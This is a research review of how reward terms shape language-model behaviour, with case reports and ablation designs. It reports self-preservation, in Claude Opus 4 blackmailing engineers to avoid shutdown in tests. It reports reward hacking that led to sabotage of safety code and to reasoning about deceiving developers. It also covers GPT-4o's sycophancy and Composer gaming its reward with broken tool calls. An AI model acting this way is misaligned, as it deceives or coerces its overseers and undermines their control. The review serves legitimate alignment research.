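In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic kept the reward the same and changed how the prompt described reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. In a programming task, for example, a model can make its program exit early with a code that the grader reads as success.

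Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through synthetic documents or the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's own training where this cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the reward had never covered. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about deceiving its developers in about half of its responses. When asked in a test to work on safety research code, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

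In other runs, the reward was the same, but the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each task, included one line describing reward hacking as acceptable or even desirable. The models still learned to cheat, at rates above 99%, but their misalignment on the other tests was 75% to 90% lower. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this method inoculation prompting. They argue that the model has learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat weakens the association.

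This result shows that a reward function alone does not determine what a model learns from it. The rewarded behaviour does not determine it either, because both groups of models learned to cheat. The reward for cheating was probably one cause of the sabotage, since preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misalignment, but it had this effect only in combination with a certain prompt and a certain pretrained model.

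It is less clear how much of the misalignment is removed by inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide such misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model might behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembles the one from training. Riché and nielsrolf (2026) raise a related objection in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If a model ties what it learns to an unusual line in the training prompt, the learned behaviour may weaken whenever that line is missing, whatever the line said. Training with an equally unusual line that doesn't mention cheating would help separate this effect from the effect of permission to cheat. So would restoring the original line during tests.

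### Longer wrong answers from the loss function

Answers grew much longer as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without prior worked examples. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and co-authors (2025) found that the GRPO loss can itself lengthen answers, especially wrong ones. Many people had taken the growth as a sign that the reward for correct answers had taught the model to think for longer.

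In the earlier group of four answers with one correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, whatever its length. The original GRPO loss then averages over the tokens of each answer, which divides the advantage by the answer's length. The table compares this with dividing by the same constant, here 1,000, for every answer:

| Wrong answer | Weight of each token, averaging within the answer | Weight of each token, constant divisor |
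|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.00058 | −0.00058 |

Under the original loss, each token of the short answer receives ten times the penalty. Suppose both answers begin with the same 99 tokens, which already contain a fatal mistake. The model then either stops with the next token or rambles on for another 901, each half the time. Stopping brings a penalty of 0.0058 on that choice, and continuing brings one of 0.00058. The average push on the log-odds of continuing is

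½ × ½ × 0.0058 − ½ × ½ × 0.00058 = +0.0013

so training makes the model more likely to ramble, although both answers earn 0. With the constant divisor, the two parts cancel and the push is zero.

The effect is reversed for correct answers, whose advantage is 1.73. Each token is reinforced by 0.0173 in a 100-token answer but only 0.00173 in a 1,000-token answer, which favours stopping early. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer and correct ones shorter. The two effects cancel if the model settles the length before the answer becomes right or wrong and accuracy doesn't depend on length, because the advantages in a group sum to 0. The bias therefore matters most for the text the model writes after an answer has already gone wrong.

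Dividing by the standard deviation scales every advantage in the group equally, so it can't by itself favour a long answer over a short one. It does change the strength of the push towards rambling. Without the division, the wrong answers in this group would have an advantage of −0.25, and the push would be less than half as strong. The division also adds weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong, which supply most of the wrong answers.

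Liu and co-authors removed both the averaging within answers and the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO. They report that it used fewer tokens and kept the model's accuracy. Longer answers under GRPO are therefore not sufficient evidence that the reward favoured longer reasoning. Some of the growth may still come from the reward, since working through more steps can help a model reach the correct answer. An increase in the length of correct answers would be better evidence of this than an increase in the average length of all answers, including incorrect ones.

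A reader can't tell from the name GRPO whether a run had this bias. Chen and colleagues write the loss as a plain sum over tokens, and Yu divides the sum by the number of tokens in the whole batch. Both versions give tokens the same weight in short and long wrong answers.

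## Case reports of behaviours traced to a reward signal in deployed models

Developers usually start looking for the cause of a deployed model's odd habit after training has finished. They can search usage logs, compare the scores of old outputs and examine saved checkpoints without training a new model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation into why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to an auxiliary reward for the playful style of the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select.

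### Creature words in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The timing suggests that the new model was responsible, but people may also have started asking about different things. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked many kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical variation in rates within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt during a deployment may have caused some of this variation. They did not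 track creature words, and 175% is a large rise, but a before-and-after comparison can't show which part of training caused it.

The mentions became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The concentration also makes it unlikely that the cause was a change affecting all responses equally. The reward could explain the concentration, but so could the Nerdy system prompt, which told the model to use language playfully and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. The users could also explain it, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more often than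 others do.

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without them. Because the outputs compared were for the same task, differences in what users ask about can't explain this pattern. It is also unlikely to be chance. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 showing the pattern. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would show it only 1.3% of the time.

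However, OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, the size of the score differences or the number of reward signals it examined. It says only that this signal stood out. If it had compared ten unrelated signals on 21 datasets, the chance of at least one doing this well would be about one in eight. With more datasets, the chance would be much smaller.

The audit also doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a more ordinary word in the same outputs and scoring them again. The habit could arise either way, because training on whole outputs reinforces everything in a high-scoring one, including words that add nothing to its score. The result would be more useful for preventing similar habits, because if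 the reward responded only to playfulness, a new playfulness reward could reinforce some other word in the same way.

The audit also does not explain why the model started using these words. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already sometimes produces, and OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training both with and without the prompt, and found that they rose together, by nearly the same proportion. It concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

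This is better evidence than the concentration among users. Neither the Nerdy prompt alone nor a change in ChatGPT's users can explain a rise during training in samples that didn't include the prompt. The equal proportions also suggest that the model learned a single change that applied with or without the prompt. If it had learned the habit separately for each condition, the words should have spread much faster with the prompt, where there were far more examples to reinforce.

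But equal growth doesn't show which reward caused it. Suppose creature words appear in 1 in 100 Nerdy responses and 1 in 7,800 others, and training triples both rates. Transfer from the Nerdy reward could cause this, but so could another reward that favoured creature words under every prompt. The audit makes the Nerdy reward the more likely source. To rule out the alternative, OpenAI would need to show that the other rewards in the same run were neutral towards these words.

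OpenAI also proposes a way the habit could pass from one model to the next. The reward makes the words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training makes the words more common still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

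This is the weakest step in the argument. The search shows that GPT-5.5 had examples to learn the habit from, but not how many came from models trained with the Nerdy reward or how much they affected GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports as fact that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes, but OpenAI wrote only that later training can spread a habit this way.

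GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the behaviour no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase could have come from the reward, the fine-tuning data or both.

The effects of OpenAI's fixes don't distinguish between these causes either. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If the former Nerdy users then received ordinary responses, mentions of "goblin" should have fallen by about two-thirds, regardless of how the model had acquired the habit. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. If a future model mentions fewer goblins, either change could be the reason. OpenAI doesn't report a training run with only the reward removed, which would show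 how much of the habit depended on the reward.

OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex for GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. It published a command that removes the instruction, so users can compare the model's behaviour with and without it. This comparison measures the instruction's effect and can show that the model still has the habit when the instruction is removed, but not where the habit came from.

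The evidence makes it likely that the Nerdy reward increased the use of creature words under the Nerdy prompt, and fairly likely that it did so elsewhere. The evidence doesn't show how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from the reward.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In the goblin case, OpenAI identified one reward that favoured the behaviour, but its explanation of an earlier problem is less specific. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

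OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and named several changes in the update. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others concerned the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that the combination may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

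Changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.30 less than a plain one under the primary reward. Adding the feedback reward gives the flattering answer an extra 0.25, so it still scores 0.05 less in total. Another change reduces its disadvantage under the primary reward to 0.20, which is also harmless alone. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.05 more, so training favours flattery. Removing either change would stop this, so both are causes of the behaviour.

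OpenAI normally tests many adjustments independently and then evaluates the combined model before launch. None of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, so it might have missed the problem even if a single change had caused it. A small A/B test, which compares versions of the model on real users, also looked favourable, but OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. A model that learned to flatter people for better ratings could do well on the same ratings in the test. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

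The withdrawal reversed all the changes together, so even if the sycophancy disappeared with the old version, that doesn't show which change had caused it. OpenAI says the feedback reward "likely" amplified the shift, and gives the plausible reason that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It reports no comparison in which only the feedback reward differed, and no rates of sycophancy before and after the update. The feedback reward likely contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much.

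### Unpunished failures in a coding agent

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new checkpoint every five hours. They trace two unwanted behaviours to the way the system converted users' reactions into rewards.

Cursor's Composer model needs tool calls to read files or run commands. The training code originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success has a reward of 1, a failure has a reward of −1, and the training method does not subtract an average from these rewards. An attempt with valid tool calls and a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A discarded example has no effect on the update, so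 it is equivalent to a reward of 0. A broken call is therefore better than a valid attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor began to count broken calls as negative examples. In this calculation, a broken call would then have a reward of −1, which is worse than the expected reward of any attempt with some chance of success.

In the other behaviour, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write. Asking questions is often useful, but nothing in the reward stopped the model from doing it more and more. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which Jackson and colleagues say stabilised the editing rate.

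Both explanations identify a specific gap in the rewards and predict how the model should behave as a result. Changing the reward after the behaviour appeared is also more informative than withdrawing a whole update. Frequent checkpoints help because a before-and-after comparison can cover a short period in which little else changes. But Jackson and colleagues describe no parallel run with the old reward and don't say whether anything else changed at the same time. Their text also gives no rates for either behaviour before and after the fix.

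Ordinary measures of success can hide this kind of behaviour. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the code improved by 2.28%. This measure could also improve if the agent avoided difficult edits. If 60 easy edits survive 90% of the time and 40 difficult ones survive 50% of the time, the overall rate is 74%. If the agent asks questions instead of attempting the difficult edits, the rate rises to 90%. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the tested version had this habit, but the example shows why they also needed to monitor how often Composer made edits.

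Cursor describes a problem with the task reward itself in training Composer 2.5. In one type of training task, the agent had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a working codebase, and the project's tests determined its reward. Cursor reports that large-scale training on artificial tasks can lead to unexpected reward hacking. Tests are only an approximate measure of whether the agent did the work as intended, so unwanted behaviour can arise without an added reward term.

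### Suspected rewards

Developers sometimes call a behaviour reward hacking without identifying the reward. Williams and colleagues use the term for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and its rate rose from 11.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 35.2 for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues don't name a reward term that caused it or report an experiment to find one.

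In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. The training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, other training (for example, on capabilities) might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left gaps in which the model fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining text. They now think the gaps, rather than accidental reward, were largely responsible, because nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools.

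Several results support this view. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that a scaled-down version of the later training, focused on alignment data, slightly reduced misalignment in a smaller model and then stopped helping. If those rewards had encouraged the behaviour, it should have become more common. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which concerned the test scenario, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more in a related test when the scenario gave the AI another name, which suggests that the good behaviour learned in safety training was partly specific to the character called Claude.

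However, the stories might have reduced blackmail even if a reward had originally encouraged it. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that improvements from better data survived further reinforcement learning, and take this as evidence against both explanations that blame the training rewards. But Anthropic describes that reinforcement learning as using environments aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether rewards for programming or other capabilities encouraged the blackmail. That possibility deserves a direct test, because MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model rewarded for cheating on programming tasks could also become misaligned elsewhere.

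### What outsiders can check

Usage data can reveal behaviours that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Williams and colleagues analysed about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. At the rate of calculator hacking they measured, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen turns would have only a 30% chance of containing at least one case. A small experiment also could not show how often real users encounter the behaviour.

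Developers choose which investigations to publish, and a harmless habit with a clear explanation makes a better story than a search that found nothing. These cases therefore can't show how often reward terms cause odd behaviour in deployed models. Anthropic's account is useful partly because it describes a suspicion about rewards that its researchers later rejected.

Outsiders also can't repeat the central step of OpenAI's goblin investigation, because the company's post gives summary percentages but not the reward model, the scored outputs or the training checkpoints. They could train an open model with a similar style reward and see whether a favoured word spreads to other prompts. If it did, that would show that the proposed mechanism can work, but not how much it contributed to ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

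## Ablation and retraining designs for attributing a behaviour to one reward term

Suppose a developer trains a model on a base reward and several added terms, one of them for a friendly style, and the model starts ending its answers with a joke. The claim that the style reward caused the jokes could mean that they would be absent or rarer without it, or that adding only the style reward to the base reward would produce them. It could also mean only that the jokes appeared sooner, and that a longer run without the style reward would have ended the same way.

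These claims call for different experiments:

| Design | What to train | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | All terms except the suspected one | Whether the behaviour needs the term, given the others |
| Add one in | The base reward and the suspected term | Whether the term suffices without the others |
| Full factorial | Every combination of terms | Whether one term's effect depends on the others |
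| Coefficient sweep | Several weights for the term, including 0 | How the behaviour changes with the weight |
| Placebo term | A term with matching statistics but no relevant content | Whether the content of the term matters |
| Replaced base reward | The same added terms with a random or different base reward | Whether the behaviour depends on what the base reward measures |
| Withdrawal | The full reward, then the same run without the term | Whether the behaviour still needs the term once the model has learned it |

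To test whether a term only made the behaviour appear sooner, the experimenter has to measure the behaviour throughout each run, not just at the end.

### Two terms that act together

Leaving a term out and adding it alone can give very different answers. Take two terms, A and B, and suppose that many runs have established how often the behaviour occurs with each combination:

| | Without B | With B |
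|---|---|---|
| Without A | 2% | 4% |
| With A | 3% | 30% |

Removing A from the full reward lowers the rate from 30% to 4%, a drop of 26 percentage points. Adding A alone raises the rate from 2% to 3%, an increase of 1 point. Both figures are correct, but neither method divides the 28-point total increase between A and B. The effects measured by removing each term in turn add up to 53 points (26 for A and 27 for B), while those measured by adding each term alone add up to 3 (1 for A and 2 for B).

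The missing 25 points are the interaction, 30 − 3 − 4 + 2. *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026) uses this formula to measure how much two parts of a business system gain from learning together. Some excess over a simple sum is normal. For example, two independent bonuses multiply the odds of a behaviour at the optimum with a KL penalty. That would give a rate of only about 6% here, so the 30% needs another explanation.

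The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the total by averaging a term's contribution over every order in which one could add the terms. *ReShap* (2026), which applies it to the inputs of a policy, gives the general formula. For a reward with n terms, it becomes

φ(A) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with A) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all sets C of the other terms, |C| is the number of terms in C, and v(C) is the behaviour rate after training with those terms. With two terms, A gets (1 + 26)/2 = 13.5 points and B gets (2 + 27)/2 = 14.5, which add up to 28. This is a reasonable way to share out responsibility, but no experiment in the table changes the rate by 13.5 points. A developer who is deciding whether to remove A from the full reward needs the figure of 26.

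Papers often add reward terms one at a time and credit each one with the gain that follows. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) does this for a model that plans before solving mathematics problems. On the 2025 AIME competition, Qwen3-4B gained 6.7 points when the researchers added a penalty on the style of its plans, and another 6.7 when they added a reward for following those plans. The credit a term gets this way depends on when it is added. In the example above, A would get 1 point if added first and 26 if added second. AIME also has only 30 problems, so each 6.7-point gain amounts to two more correct answers.

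Interactions can also hide a cause. If either term alone raised the rate from 2% to 30%, and both together also gave 30%, removing one term at a time would show no effect from either. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found this pattern with a training setting. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated limit on its success rate from 0.52 to 0.61 when they added the change to a basic method, but removing it from their final method, which included several other improvements, made little difference to an 8B model.

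A full factorial experiment would reveal both kinds of interaction, but n terms need 2ⁿ arms, so five terms need 32. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple difference between two arms also takes twice as many runs per arm. Even in simulation, this soon requires a lot of compute. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained over 500 policies for simulated upper-limb movements, but used only one or three runs for some conditions.

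### What leaving terms out has shown

The answer also depends on which behaviour the experimenter measures, because the same term can improve one result and worsen another. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) used five reward terms to train Qwen3-4B to use software tools, then retrained it with each term set to zero in turn. Without the term for the quality of a tool call's arguments, the model lost 4.2 points on one benchmark but scored higher on another. The paper suggests that the model went back to calling tools aggressively once bad arguments no longer lowered its reward.

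Removing several terms at once gives less specific information than removing one. In *What Broke & Why*, a search agent trained without any auxiliary rewards collapsed into making excessive tool calls, so at least one of those rewards was probably needed to prevent this, but this experiment can't show which. The book says that some of its experiments on removing individual rewards are unfinished, and it treats its guide to what each reward does as partly a hypothesis.

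Models trained with the same reward term can perform differently depending on their starting point. *TRACE* (2026) trained agents to identify the factors behind a result and measured how often they named all of them correctly. Supervised training alone gave a score of 0.637. Further reinforcement learning with partial credit lowered this to 0.596, but adding a reward for complete answers raised it to 0.757. With the same full reward but no supervised training first, the model reached only 0.434.

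### A reward for length alone

A well-known test of sufficiency comes from early work on human-feedback training. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7B Llama models with PPO on three sets of questions or conversations. They compared learned reward models with a reward that depended only on length:

1 − | length / L − 1 |

This reward is 1 at the target length L and falls on either side. With L = 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5. The table shows how often each version beat the model as it was before reinforcement learning, according to simulated human judges:

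| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward reproduced most of the gain on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets. On RLCD, however, the gain nearly disappeared without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetitive text, so it had to learn to write more descriptive ones.

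This result doesn't show that the learned reward worked only by making answers longer. On WebGPT, the two policies won about equally often but were quite different, with answers averaging 118 tokens under the length reward and 230 under the learned reward. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to the learned reward on RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72. In comparisons with the ordinary PPO model, the model trained with the penalty won 44% of the time, and the model before reinforcement learning won 37%. Part of the gain therefore remained when answers lengthened much less.

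### Sweeps, placebos and replaced base rewards

If a reward term causes a behaviour, one might expect a larger weight to produce more of it. For example, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the formula for the optimum predicts that joke bonuses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would raise the rate of jokes from 2% to 5%, 13% and 53%, respectively. A sweep over bonus sizes can test this prediction, although a short run may not reach the optimum.

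Under group normalization, the curve of results against a reward term's weight can be flat even when the term causes the behaviour. In Yu's experiments with a length penalty, final accuracy without any filter was 0.055, 0.080 and 0.000 at weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With the outcome filter, it was 0.764, 0.754 and 0.736. Someone who saw only the unfiltered runs might conclude that the penalty didn't matter, because changing its weight hardly changed the result. A sweep needs an arm with a weight of 0 to rule out this mistake.

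A placebo term, like those in Wang's prediction experiments, enters training the same way as the original signal but without its content. One method is to shuffle a term's scores among the answers to each prompt. This preserves the mean and spread of the group's scores, but the scores no longer depend on what the answers contain. If the original scores were related to correctness, shuffling only among answers with the same base reward is better, because a full shuffle would change the spread of the total reward.

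A plausible substitute for a reward term can have effects of its own. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) scored each step taken by household agents, using either a learned decision model or a simple rule. The rule gave 1 for a valid action that had some effect and did not repeat an earlier step with the same result. It removed useless actions faster than the decision model did, but the agents began looking around and checking their inventory, which satisfied the rule without helping the task. The run with the rule ended near the untrained policy. Each condition had only one run, but the change in actions fits what the rule rewarded.

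An experimenter can test the base reward by replacing it with a random one, as in *Spurious Rewards*. *DR Tulu* (2025) used this control for a model that writes research reports. Rewards based on rubrics (lists of criteria for each question) improved the model more than random rewards did, so the content of the rubrics contributed to the gain.

If a behaviour disappears under a random base reward, the original reward's content was necessary, but it may have acted together with another term. The experimenter can test this by repeating both arms without the added terms. If the behaviour then appears with the original base reward but not with the random one, the experimenter has good reason to attribute it to what the base reward measures.

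### Removing a term during a run

Withdrawing a reward term partway through training shows whether a behaviour still depends on that term. This run needs a parallel run that keeps the term, since the behaviour might have faded anyway. If the behaviour continues after withdrawal, the term may still have caused it, because a learned behaviour can persist when no remaining reward discourages it.

The effect of removing a reward term can depend on when it is removed. Wang gradually reduced the weight of the prediction reward to 0 in the household agents that otherwise collapsed. In one run, the agent's behaviour was already deteriorating by about update 57, when the weight had fallen from 0.1 to about 0.068. The run then collapsed and did not recover during about 30 updates with almost no prediction reward. When Wang reduced the weight to 0 earlier, while success was still rising, the model ended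 with a success rate of 40.1%, compared with 49.5% for agents that never received the prediction reward.

Taken alone, the late withdrawal would suggest that the prediction reward had nothing to do with the collapse. The early withdrawal shows that the agent needed continued exposure to the reward in order to collapse, though only one run tested each schedule. (Designers who fade out shaping rewards on purpose face the same question of timing.)

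### Comparing models at the same point

Experimenters usually compare arms after the same number of training steps. This can confuse faster learning with learning something different. Suppose the joke experiment gives these results:

| | Success at step 200 | Jokes at step 200 | Success at step 400 | Jokes at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the style reward | 40% | 5% | 60% | 12% |
| With the style reward | 60% | 12% | 70% | 16% |

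After the same number of training steps, the model with the style reward jokes more than the model without it. Both models joke in 12% of answers when their success rate is 60%, which suggests that the reward sped up learning and that joking increased as the model learned. If the model with the style reward joked in 25% of answers at that success rate, the reward would also have changed what the model learned.

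Matching on base reward removes part of the effect that the experiment is meant to measure if jokes help the model succeed. One arm may also never reach the other's success rate. Success scores are noisy, so the experimenter should fix the rule for choosing checkpoints in advance, for example by taking the first checkpoint where the average of three tests reaches 60%.

For language models, comparing checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the reference model also helps, because an arm with larger updates may change many habits at once, including jokes. Matching on KL shows whether the style reward led to more jokes for the same total amount of change. But the jokes contribute to the divergence too. Raising their rate from 2% to 30% accounts for at least 0.58 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), which is a small part of a total of 20 nats but more than half of a total of 1.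 If the suspected term is the KL penalty itself, matching on KL removes most of its effect.

Khatri and colleagues separate speed from the final level by fitting a curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here R is the average reward on held-out problems, C is the computing time used and R₀ is the starting reward. A is the level the curve approaches, C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, a run with C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours reaches 0.47 after 2,000 GPU-hours and one with C_mid = 2,000 reaches 0.40, but more training would close this gap.

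They concluded that length penalties and advantage normalization mainly change the speed of learning. Early comparisons were misleading for some choices. For example, smaller batches could look better at first but ended at a lower level. Three repeated runs gave a margin of about 0.02 for A, so they could treat smaller differences as noise. However, the curve describes success on the task, and it may not fit the way a side behaviour rises and falls.

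### Retuning and shared checkpoints

When rewards are normalized within a group, removing one term can strengthen the updates from the others. Suppose the base reward has a standard deviation of 0.4 within a group, the style reward has one of 0.3, and the two are uncorrelated. The total then has a standard deviation of 0.5, so normalization multiplies differences in the base reward by 2. Without the style reward, it multiplies them by 2.5, so the ablated arm also receives 25% stronger updates from the base reward. Dividing by the full reward's standard deviation in both arms would avoid this.

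Retraining without a reward term while keeping every other setting fixed tests what the same run would have done without that term. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) did this for a research agent, keeping the starting model, data, schedule and weights on the remaining reward terms the same. Removing the reward for search quality lowered the average benchmark score from 51.7 to 49.1. But a learning rate chosen for the full reward may not suit the reduced one, so a poor result might come from the learning rate instead of the missing term.

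Retuning each arm tests what a developer could have achieved without the term. Jeon and colleagues tuned the shaping weights but kept the baseline weights fixed. For a fair comparison, every arm should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the experimenter should choose among them by base reward, not by the behaviour under study. The chosen settings then need new runs, because if ten settings are equally good, the best of ten noisy results will be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true average.

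Starting both arms from a shared checkpoint saves computing time and removes chance differences from earlier training, but it can only test the term's effect from that point on. *DR Tulu* split a run at step 650 into arms with and without a citation reward and found comparable performance. The run had already used the citation reward before the split, so the result doesn't show what that reward contributed in the first 650 steps.

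Both branches also need to be tested at the same training steps. *TAD* (2026) started three altered versions of a robot-training run from its step-150 checkpoint and tested them at step 300. One improved its success rate by 7.8 points over the starting checkpoint, but *TAD* tested the unaltered run only at steps 150 and 280. As the paper notes, these results can't separate the effect of the change from the effect of longer training.

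Comparisons across experiments often mix several changes. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a model to find cited papers, with or without a bonus when the right paper appeared in its search results. On a subset of the data, the model was more accurate without the bonus, but on the larger set there was no evidence of a difference. Training with and without the bonus used the same settings at each data size, but memory settings and computing time also differed between the sizes, so the experiment can't show why the effect of the bonus changed.

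### How many runs to train

Ten thousand test answers from one trained model give a precise estimate of that model's behaviour, but not of the reward's effect, because another run with the same reward may turn out differently. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small Qwen model to respond to a made-up word with a code word. In three runs with the same settings, the model gave the code word in 100%, 40% and 70% of test answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten simulated robots with identical settings and divided them into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016), although only the random seeds varied.

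The number of independent training runs therefore determines how reliable a comparison is. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose this number from the size of the effect and the acceptable rates of error. If each run counts as showing the behaviour or not, the standard approximation for the number of runs per arm is

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

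Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs that show the behaviour in each arm, and p̄ is their average. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For p₁ = 30% and p₂ = 5%, the square roots are 0.537 and 0.507, so n = (1.05 + 0.43)² / 0.0625, or about 35 runs per arm. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with small numbers, requires just over 40. For distinguishing 30% from 15%, the formula gives about 120 runs per arm.

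This calculation also requires a definition of when a run shows the behaviour. Nautiyal used a threshold of 10% of test answers. Measuring the average rate instead usually needs fewer runs, because it distinguishes a model that jokes in 11% of answers from one that jokes in 90%. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of perhaps ten seeds, run in both arms, to estimate the standard deviation of the difference between arms. If that is 10 points and the smallest difference of interest is 5 points, the usual formula gives 7.85 × (10/5)², or about 32 pairs of runs.

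### What one or two large runs can support

Few projects have enough computing time for 70 large runs. Each of Khatri and colleagues' leave-one-out runs took 16,000 GPU-hours, so 70 would take 1.12 million GPU-hours, nearly three times the total for their whole study.

With one run in each arm, chance is hard to rule out. If 30% of runs show the behaviour regardless of the term, there is a 21% probability that the run with the term shows it and the run without it does not. Even if every run with the term shows the behaviour and no run without it does, an exact two-sided test needs at least four runs per arm to reach significance at the 5% level. Yu reports a false alarm in which ignoring groups of answers with identical outcomes seemed to lower the final reward from 0.5625 to 0.4125 in one pair of runs. With a second seed, the rewards were 0.55 and 0.5375.

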